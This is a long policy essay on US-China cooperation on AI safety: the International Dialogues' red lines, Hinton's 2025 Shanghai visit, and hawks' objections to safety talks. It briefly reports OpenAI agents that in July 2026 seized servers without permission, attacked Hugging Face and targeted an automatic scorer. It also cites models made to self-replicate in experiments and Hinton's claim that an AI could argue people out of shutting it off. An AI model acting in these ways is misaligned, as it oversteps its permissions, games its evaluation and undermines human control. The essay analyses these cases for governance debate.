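Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined in July 2025. According to Secrss, a Chinese security website, CAICT led the release of the expanded version the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the commitments closely follow those that companies from around the world made in Seoul. It also reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept their Seoul commitments.

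The Venice signatories had asked states to fund AI safety institutes. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to such institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. An official of China's main planning agency later said that the association had government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its creation pivotal but say it faces substantial challenges at home. Other countries had been setting up such institutes since 2023, so China had plenty of examples besides the Venice text.

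Incident reporting, another Venice proposal, reached the two governments in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal that they notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The presidents' summit that month still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In May, a month after the London meeting, the two governments had agreed to new AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic's announcement about Mythos is at least as likely to have prompted that agreement as the London statement.

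Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders, has made the strongest claim for the statements' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he says that many governments, including China's, have used them as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies, but he does not name a particular law or policy. The ITU, a United Nations agency, cites the first two statements in its report, so at least some people who write official reports have read them.

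Chinese policy was already moving in this direction before the dialogues began. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, as the Ditchley meeting was starting. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts that the initiative encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks and supported United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The dialogues' statements cannot have caused the initiative. They probably helped Chinese and Western experts settle on the same few ideas, especially red lines, but there is no public evidence that they changed a government's decision.

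Neither the United States nor China has adopted the five red lines as binding rules. The closest they have come is a 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which is not one of the five. A separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its *Individual Signatories* page includes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the Dialogues' consensus statement in Shanghai two months earlier.

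### Whether AI systems have crossed the lines

On any ordinary reading, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed the line on power seeking, because OpenAI's agents took control of servers without permission. The agents also carried out a cyberattack on their own, which crossed the line on cyberattacks if the damage was serious enough. The attack probably did not cross the line on deception, because the agents' main target was the automatic scorer rather than their designers.

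Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported in December 2024 that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. One of the researchers, Xudong Pan, later signed the Shanghai statement. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the software tools to do it, so the models did not escape on their own. But the Beijing line forbids the ability to replicate without human help, and the experiment suggests that some models were already close to having that ability.

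The line's wording on self-improvement has a weakness. AI already does much of the work of building new AI at companies such as Anthropic, but this does not cross the line because people approve of it and take part. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin without crossing the line, as long as people kept approving each of the steps, even if they no longer understood them.

The London signatories came close to saying that AI had crossed the line on weapons, but they did not declare that any model had done so. They cited controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial virology uplift" in planning laboratory procedures, compared with using the internet alone. Planning a procedure is still some way from designing a weapon. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold in its own risk monitoring, according to the list of articles in its *AI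 Safety in China*.

Nobody has the authority to settle these cases. The Beijing signatories wanted reliable tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. They also wanted regulators who could stop dangerous models from operating. After the July attack, OpenAI investigated its own agents and decided how much the outside investigators could publish.

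## Hinton's visit to Shanghai in July 2025

Hinton arrived in Shanghai on 22 July 2025 for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety and then the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI conference. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) reports that it was his first long-haul trip in years and that he was eager to fill his schedule. He did not appear at the press event on the evening of 25 July, where Andrew Yao and other scientists released the dialogue's statement. But that week he spoke privately to senior Chinese officials and publicly to a large audience, so he could make his case for cooperation directly to one of the two governments most important to it.

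### The meeting with Chen Jining

On the morning of 24 July, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies. Yao also attended, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

In the Shanghai Municipal Government's brief English account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and hoped to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The guests praised Shanghai's progress. In a fuller version that Geopolitechs translated, they also called development and safety equally important. Neither account mentions AI takeover or loss of control, and both attribute the same views to all four guests, so readers cannot tell what Hinton himself said.

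That October, Hinton told the American comedian Jon Stewart about a much franker conversation. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he had talked to a Politburo member, an engineer who had done postdoctoral work at Imperial College London. Hinton did not name the man, but Chen, who studied at Imperial, fits the description. Hinton said this official understood very well that AI will become more intelligent than people and that somebody has to work out how to stop it taking over.

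Hinton's account deserves some weight because he was present. But a politician hosting a famous guest has good reason to agree with him, and agreeing in private did not commit Chen to anything.

### The speech on 26 July

Hinton gave a talk at the conference's opening ceremony titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" Geopolitechs published an English text of the talk that reads like a translation back from Chinese, so it is a better guide to the order of his argument than to his exact words.

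Hinton began by describing two old approaches to AI. One treats intelligence as reasoning, in which a program applies rules to symbols. The other, which he traced to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, starts from learning in a network. In 1985 he built a tiny language model to combine the two. It gave each word a set of features and used the features of earlier words to predict the next one. He considers today's large language models its descendants, which have more layers and work from far more words.

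Hinton compared words to Lego bricks that have thousands of dimensions and change shape to fit their neighbours. In this analogy, understanding a sentence means finding shapes that fit together. He concluded that people and language models understand language in nearly the same way. Many researchers would dispute this, but his warning doesn't depend on it, because an AI could outwit people without understanding language as they do.

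He then compared digital computers with brains. Any suitable computer can run a copy of a digital model, so the model survives the loss of its hardware if someone has saved its connection strengths. This requires transistors to behave in exactly the same way every time, which takes a lot of power. A brain runs on about 30 watts, but each brain is wired differently, so nobody can copy one person's connections into another's head.

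People therefore have to share knowledge through language, and Hinton estimated that a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information. Developers do something similar in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. Identical copies of a digital model can share knowledge much faster. Each copy can learn from different experience, and then they all average their connection strengths, so every copy gains from what the others learned.

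A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. A model that uses 16 bits for each of a trillion connections holds 16 trillion bits, which would take about 5,000 years to pass on at 100 bits a second. Many of those bits are redundant, but the gap would still be vast. This part of the speech gives a good reason to expect digital systems to learn more than any person can, but no reason to think they would want control.

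Hinton repeated his usual argument about subgoals and the off switch. He said an AI could talk people out of switching it off as easily as an adult persuades a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it. Getting rid of AI is impossible, he said, because it is too useful in medicine, education and other fields, and because other countries would keep it even if one gave it up.

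The tiger comparison leaves out the option of keeping today's AI but not making it more capable. That is closer to what Hinton has asked for since he joined the calls to slow AI development.

He ended by asking the leading AI countries to form a community of safety institutes, and admitted that nobody yet knows how to make AI benevolent. According to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), he said the techniques for this "may be moderately independent" of those that make AI smarter. This was more cautious than his phrase "more or less independent" in December.

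The Geopolitechs text is probably incomplete. It does not mention the Cold War, although other reports say that Hinton drew a comparison to it in Shanghai.

### Zhou Bowen's doubt

Late that afternoon, Hinton came from a closed-door meeting to a hotel conference hall, where the audience stood to applaud him. He was there to talk with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

They started with consciousness, which Hinton believes some chatbots already have. He thinks people reject the idea because they misunderstand the words they use for the mind, and he illustrated this with a puzzle about many thin rods thrown into the air and frozen in place. Most people guess that about as many will be within one degree of vertical as within one degree of horizontal. In fact about 114 times as many will be near horizontal, because a rod can be vertical in only one way but horizontal in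 any compass direction. The puzzle shows that people can be badly wrong about familiar words, but not that they are wrong about consciousness.

Zhou then said he liked the plan to share safety methods but doubted that one method could keep an AI benevolent at every level of intelligence. Newton's laws work for slow objects, he said, but physicists need Einstein's near the speed of light. Hinton replied that a universal method was only his hope. He agreed that the techniques would probably have to change as AI became smarter, and said this was a reason to start the research now.

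If Zhou is right, sharing becomes more delicate, because the country with the most advanced AI would be the first to need each new method, and offering it to others could reveal how far ahead it was. But a country a few months behind would receive the method before needing it for its own models, which is when it would be most useful.

In his own work, Zhou assumes that safety and capability are closely connected. Concordia AI reports that in 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which the two should improve in step. At the 2025 conference he suggested five levels of advanced AI, with stricter safety standards at each. A fourth-level system would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and would need to be able to reflect on its own behaviour.

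In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), officials in Xuhui, the district that hosted the event, called the conversation "thought-provoking" and listed the laboratory's latest advances, but left out Hinton's warnings and Zhou's doubts.

### The meeting with Long Teng

During the conference, which ran from 26 to 28 July, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and other ministry officials. Long told him that China "attaches great importance to both the development and safety of AI", according to Concordia AI. Hinton said that AI must stay under human control and that it was a promising area for cooperation between all nations.

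This official account is closer to Hinton's public message than the account of Chen's meeting, though it leaves out which dangers they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised dangers such as loss of control with both men, since his public speeches at the conference focused heavily on such dangers. The science ministry would be a natural partner for the institutes he wants, but Concordia AI reports no promise from Long to set one up or to share research.

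### What the hosts were promoting

The conference was also a trade fair and a diplomatic event. More than 1,200 guests from at least 30 countries attended its opening, and over 800 companies exhibited products, including 40 large language models and 60 robots.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, gave the opening speech. He wanted countries to spread existing AI more widely, work together on new technology and agree on global rules as soon as possible. He said people should always control AI, and he called AI an international public good, meaning mainly that poorer countries should be able to use it. The scientists' Venice statement had used nearly the same phrase about AI safety, meaning that everyone benefits when a dangerous system is made safe.

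Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation has since been set up. According to Global Times (2025), Chinese officials presented it as a response to demands from developing countries and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI. At a meeting of ministers during the conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it.

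The same day, the conference released a 13-point plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most points concern development, including data, energy, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. Under the point on safety, countries should assess risks, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and fund research on making AI easier to interpret. The plan makes the United Nations the main channel for global rules, while the American plan of the same week emphasised American leadership.

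The Chinese plan does not refer to superintelligence or AI takeover, although "controllability" is one of its aims. The part closest to Hinton's proposal encourages leading countries to set up joint laboratories and recognise each other's safety tests, but its purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Concordia AI notes that no public body is responsible for carrying out the plan.

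Hinton and his hosts agreed on human control of AI and on cooperation. His suggestion that each country do its own research also suited the Chinese government, which insists on national sovereignty. However, they may have meant different things by control. In China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A chatbot that criticised the party would violate that kind of control without threatening humanity. Still, a party so determined to control AI has good reason to fear an AI takeover, as Hinton's argument implies.

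The hosts' enthusiasm for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with his warning. Free models help poorer countries, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some Chinese speakers warned about loss of control. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not known whether he told the Politburo this. Still, his speech is better evidence that people with access to China's leaders share Hinton's concern than a polite official readout would be.

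### Coverage and sceptics

Chinese news outlets reported the warning that officials had left out of their accounts. Jin and Qian led their article with it, and China Daily covered both Hinton's tiger analogy and his appeal for cooperation. *数字智能是否会取代生物智能?* (Chen and Li, 2025), a long Chinese-language feature in the Global Times that shared its title with the speech, described an earlier lecture at Oxford in which Hinton said that people would probably be unable to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control. *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight*, published by the Shanghai-based outlet Sixth Tone, gave Hinton one paragraph and was mostly about the new organisation and companies' good works.

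The speech and slides also spread quickly through AI groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Chinese reporters connected the tiger with a proverb that raising one invites disaster, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). That article is unsigned and overstates the conference's length by a day, so its claim that the warnings went viral needs some caution.

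Coverage outside China often focused on rivalry. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke described a "geopolitical contest for supremacy", days after Trump said America would win the AI race. In Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'*, the analyst Tom Nunlist asked whether Beijing's vision would gain support while the United States turned inward. The focus on rivalry was fair, since Li was offering developing countries an alternative to American leadership.

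Dong (2025) published one of the more pointed Chinese responses, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, in September. Dong wrote that Hinton had used almost the same title for every speech since 2023, and that scientists and policymakers had "nodded gravely" in response. Dong argued that this apparent consensus hides "a profound paradox", because experts have identified shared risks at one conference after another. Nodding doesn't commit a government to anything, so Hinton's warm reception is weak evidence that China would cooperate when doing so required major sacrifices.

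Richard Sutton, a Canada-based computer scientist who had appeared at the same session as Hinton and Zhou in July, returned to Shanghai that September. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told another conference that fear of AI is "exaggerated" and that some of the people and organisations stoking it benefit from it. His point about motives does not settle whether AI could take over. The city's website publicised his view as readily as it had Hinton's visit, which suggests that officials wanted famous scientists in Shanghai whatever those scientists thought about the danger.

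### What the visit changed

The visit most clearly changed Hinton's opinion of China. He told Stewart that he came away more optimistic about preventing takeover, because Chinese leaders understood the danger "in a way American politicians don't". He now expected China and Europe to lead the cooperation, with no leadership from the United States for another three and a half years. Chang and Hsiao report that he cited his invitation to Shanghai when he praised Chinese officials to the *Financial Times* that September. A few meetings with officials who had agreed to see him are weak evidence for these conclusions.

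There is much less evidence that he changed Chinese policy. Li proposed the new organisation and the conference released its plan on the day of Hinton's speech, so the speech cannot have shaped either. Li's main messages were also very similar to those he gave in 2024. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 conference, up from 15 the year before, although one of the main sessions focused on safety for the first time.

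In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in person for the first time and asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies recounts in DigiChina's *Forum*. Chatham House reports that China, in its vision for governing AI, now opposes systems that train themselves and become a superintelligence beyond human control. This position is much closer to Hinton's message than anything in the 2025 plan, but it is also very close to what Zheng said in Shanghai, and Zheng had briefed the Politburo three months before Hinton arrived. Hinton may have reinforced a concern that Chinese leaders were already hearing from their own scientists, but there is no public evidence that he caused the change.

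## The objections of national-security hawks

National-security hawks in this debate put keeping or widening the American lead over China ahead of agreements with it. Few if any have published a reply to Hinton, to his Shanghai visit or to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They argue mostly with American politicians and executives who want to slow AI down or discuss it with China, but their objections also apply to Hinton's position.

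The closest thing to an exchange came in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with four researchers, two of them Chinese. Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, answered that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The other Chinese guest, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

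Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Sanders replied that if Trump could meet Xi Jinping, American scientists could meet Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). That is a fair defence of holding the meeting, but the hawks' better arguments concern what such a meeting could lead to.

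### A lead large enough to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the lead-first argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that an intelligence explosion could follow. Developers would then need time to make each new system safe. A country with a lead of one or two years could pause for some months without losing it, but a country only one or two months ahead could not. On this view, the lead is a safety measure, and anything that shrinks it makes a takeover more likely.

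Hinton hopes that governments will cooperate once they understand the danger. But Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see how much power it would give whoever builds it first.

In the earlier game, learning more about AI could make a government both more afraid of a takeover and keener to race. Suppose the government raises its estimate of the takeover risk from 10% to 30%, but also decides that winning the race alone is worth 10 points instead of 5. It would still lose 10 points in a takeover, so its expected payoff from racing alone rises from 5 − 1 = 4 points to 10 − 3 = 7.

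Aschenbrenner favored an agreement with China only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept safety rules in return.

Hawks usually propose to keep the American lead by restricting China's access to chips. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for tighter export controls and action against smuggling. In an essay later that month, Amodei wrote that building AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI for a while, and could use it to make their lead last.

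Hawks have since made the argument more urgent. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who contrasts AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may find it "impossible" to "ever catch up". Brose wants people to be as careful as possible without slowing down.

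Brose's reasoning undermines Aschenbrenner's. If a lost lead can never be regained, the leader can never be sure that it is safe to pause. It may therefore never use its lead to take precautions, in which case the lead would not protect against takeover.

Hawks warn that a country which falls behind in AI can never recover, but they also accuse China of catching up by copying American systems. These claims are hard to reconcile unless copying always leaves the copier a step behind. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans despite the chip controls, which suggests that leads in AI are easier to close than Brose fears, at least so far.

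*Racing to the Precipice* lends the hawks some support, because in its model a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions the further ahead it is. At the highest enmity, a team with a lead of 0.8 takes 80% of full precautions, and a team with a lead of 0.1 takes 10%. Nobody can say what number a lead of a few months corresponds to, but it is probably closer to the low end of the scale, where teams take fewer precautions.

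The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, notes that Aschenbrenner himself admits that controlling AI much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem". If an American project could kill everyone, Washington has a reason to seek limits even when it is ahead. This is the best reply to the lead-first argument, but its strength depends on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk from an American project at 1% and fears Chinese domination could accept this reasoning and still prefer to race.

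The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* makes a different case for staying ahead, arguing that safety rules "tend to follow power, not precede it". This is partly right, since companies everywhere copy the leading developers. But staying ahead only helps if the leading country has rules worth following. Hinton complained on *Firing Line* that AI in the United States is almost entirely unregulated and that the federal government had suggested letting AI companies regulate themselves, which he called absurd, according to 观察者网's translation.

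The objection therefore supports keeping a lead, and it is a strong argument against a slowdown that binds only Americans. It is much weaker against Hinton's plan to share safety methods, which would not change that lead.

### Whether Beijing keeps its word

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama each promised that their country would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets for its own businesses. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun before the pledge. But in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

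China has also broken off talks over unrelated disputes. It cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments held their first nuclear arms control talks in almost five years that November, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

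The suspensions may matter more for AI than the broken pledge. An emergency channel is of little use if one side refuses to answer during a dispute, because that is when a rogue AI agent would be easiest to mistake for a deliberate attack.

Jack Butler extends the point to the Cold War in a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reprints. He concedes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit nuclear weapons "to some extent", but says that the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only credible American force made them comply. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports him. A large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which breached the treaty on missile defences, supports him only in part, because American satellites found it in 1983 and the treaty survived. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989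 and later took the radar down.

China could make its own list of agreements the United States has abandoned. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits, and Trump has twice withdrawn the country from the Paris climate agreement. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American promise on AI would outlast the next election.

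Hinton's argument assumes that China's rulers want to stay in power, not that they are honest. China gained from breaking the 2015 pledge because stolen designs helped its companies, but it would gain nothing from letting an AI escape. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, made almost the same point in November 2026, saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". But China could gain from secretly continuing to build more capable AI during an agreed slowdown. Its record of broken promises is therefore a good reason not to rely on Chinese restraint that nobody can check, but a poor reason to avoid telling China how to keep its AI under control.

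Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is the right aim, but the brakes would depend on verification methods that are not ready.

### Doubts about Chinese safety practice

Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that even a sincere promise is worth little if the government making it cannot carry it out. He and Hannah Kelley wrote in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, that the biggest danger from Chinese AI was an accident, because Beijing has been lax about technological hazards and has handled crises badly. *Catalyzing Crisis*, his 2024 report with Caleb Withers, treats the conditions in which people develop AI as one source of catastrophic risk, alongside the technology's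 new abilities and technical flaws.

More recent evidence is mixed. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results with a model release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The same research found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Papers are easier to produce than safe products, so the first figure is probably a better measure of what companies do. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

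Hawks can also cite the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which concluded that the Chinese government backed the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was growth through AI. The association can still do useful research, but other countries would be unwise to treat its existence as proof that the government is concerned about AI's dangers.

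Drexel's worry is real, but it supports cooperation on safety, which most hawks resist. If a careless Chinese laboratory could cause a disaster that reaches Americans, the United States benefits when Chinese safety improves. It shared the design of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union for that reason. Carelessness is not unique to China either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

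### What Beijing might gain from talks

A country that is behind in AI can use safety talks to ask for chips in return for its cooperation, learn from the other side's experts, and keep negotiating while cautious American companies wait for the result. None of this requires China to break an agreement, so better verification would not prevent it.

The worry about chips has the most evidence. When Xi came to Washington in September 2026 for a summit that covered AI, his main requests included looser chip controls, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That week Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, told the United Nations Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Trump has already loosened the controls once, so hawks have some reason to fear that he would do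 it again in exchange for a promise about safety.

Fox reported that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called Sanders's panel "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft, and wanted extreme protections against Chinese infiltration. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* presented the two Chinese guests as closely tied to the Communist Party. Xue works at Tsinghua University, as do Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the founders of the International Dialogues. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future traced scans of American government and business networks to a computer at Tsinghua, which is a reason for Americans to be careful about what they say to colleagues there but not evidence against any particular professor.

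Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that the exchange was one-sided. According to Fox News, China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, and had prevented the founders from leaving the country during its review. Harrigan thought it absurd to give such a government a say in American policy while it locked down its own AI. Events in July 2026 gave him some support. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a group of congressional advisers visiting China. The advisers had arrived just as the United States accused the Chinese company Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

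Governments can reduce these dangers by deciding in advance what to discuss. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, acknowledges that experts at unofficial dialogues could let slip what their country's AI can do. It lists subjects that are unlikely to cause this, such as lessons from risk assessments and outside audits, the effects of each country's AI regulations, and which risks a country can deal with alone. The list is sensible but rather tame. Hinton's safety institutes would exchange results from tests on each country's best models. Bucknall and colleagues compared kinds of research and found that leaks are more likely in this kind of exchange.

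On chips, Thorbecke wants the two governments to keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that neither trades tariff or chip concessions for promises about a danger both face. This would be the cleanest solution, but it is difficult because the same leaders handle both subjects, often at the same summit.

Less evidence supports the fear of a Chinese plot to slow America down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A government that wanted to use safety to hold back American companies might have welcomed the essay. But Amodei also asked for chip controls on China to continue, and Beijing may have objected only to that.

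A few guarded conversations between professors add little to the risk that China will steal American AI secrets. The United States already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American models, which people can do without meeting anyone, by sending a model huge numbers of questions.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

Many Chinese officials and commentators think safety talks are an American device for holding China back. Thorbecke recounts that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the 2026 talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Washington has justified its blacklists and chip controls on national security grounds, and it could plausibly cite safety next. In a July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and opposed "overstretching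 the national security concept".

Amodei's essay confirmed the suspicion for some. According to ABC News, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The newspaper had a point, since the essay did propose that the United States slow China down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products there.

American and Chinese hawks looking at the same talks each expect the other side to use safety as a weapon, and each can cite a real policy as evidence. Their actions also reinforce these suspicions, since Chinese companies that avoid American visitors seem to be hiding something, and new American controls look like proof of containment. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions.

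Some members of the Chinese establishment take another view. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for a revival of official talks, according to AI Safety in China. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the need for cooperation was growing. People with these careers seldom contradict their government in public, so the Chinese government probably both wants talks and distrusts them.

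This objection is awkward for Hinton because both governments could agree that an AI takeover would be terrible and still refuse the measures to prevent it. Safety methods that a country can test at home might still be acceptable because they give its rival no leverage, but Beijing sees any limit on chips as similar to the export controls it already resents.

### Lending credit to a repressive government

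China uses AI to censor speech and monitor people. Critics therefore object to treating its government as a responsible partner, even if it keeps its promises. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, complained that the presence of Xue and Zeng at the Capitol helped legitimise China's approach to AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Communist Party.

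The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents in dictatorships, makes a more careful version of the argument in HRF (2026). Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the authorities have silenced the journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who might challenge harm from AI. The foundation therefore warns foreigners not to mistake the lack of visible opposition for public agreement. It asks policymakers to be cautious about cooperation but does not ask them to refuse it.

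Its argument matters in practice even to someone indifferent to human rights, because in a country where critics risk punishment, outsiders are less likely to hear about a dangerous experiment or a covered-up accident. Agreements that rely on whistleblowers are weakest there.

Another danger is that if negotiators wrote a broad standard for "safe" AI, China could present censorship as a way of meeting it. When Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about AI's effects on children, Xue mentioned rules on internet information and recent rules to ensure that information is accurate and true. Many countries worry about false information, but in China the party decides what is true. Negotiators can avoid this problem by leaving out what chatbots may say and covering only loss of control and misuse such as biological weapons, which is already roughly the scope of Hinton's proposal.

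American presidents have faced this choice before. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 arms agreements with a Soviet government that was sending dissidents to labour camps and psychiatric hospitals, and few people now think he should have refused. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, Western governments recognised Europe's borders, as Moscow badly wanted, and the Soviet Union accepted provisions on human rights. Soviet dissidents could then cite the agreement, and they set up groups to monitor their government's compliance, though the police arrested many of them.

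Preventing an AI takeover would protect Chinese dissidents as well as the Communist Party. The objection still has weight against some forms of cooperation. Sharing a way to make AI refuse to seize power is easy to defend, but helping to build a model that never disobeys its government would be much harder to justify, because the same obedience would help the police.

### Threats and cooperation together

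Some of the best-known proposals belong to neither camp. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, starts from a belief close to Hinton's, that if one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether the project succeeds or fails. The country might control the system and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and leave nobody safe.

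Hinton concludes that the shared danger will lead governments to help each other, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that governments will sabotage each other and that the expectation of sabotage can keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival racing to build superintelligence could begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no government should try to race ahead. The three opposed a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project because China would probably notice it and respond.

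The strategy also calls for the United States to strengthen its economy and armed forces, for example by making more chips at home, since most now come from Taiwan. Finally, it calls for governments to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists. The three think Washington and Beijing share an interest in this, as they did with nuclear and biological weapons.

Deterrence of this kind requires governments to tell each other roughly where their limits lie. A threat works only if the other side knows what will trigger it, and a government that misreads an ordinary training run as a rush to build superintelligence could start a war by mistake. That makes it less surprising that Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement, since governments that recognise the same red line also know what would trigger a response.

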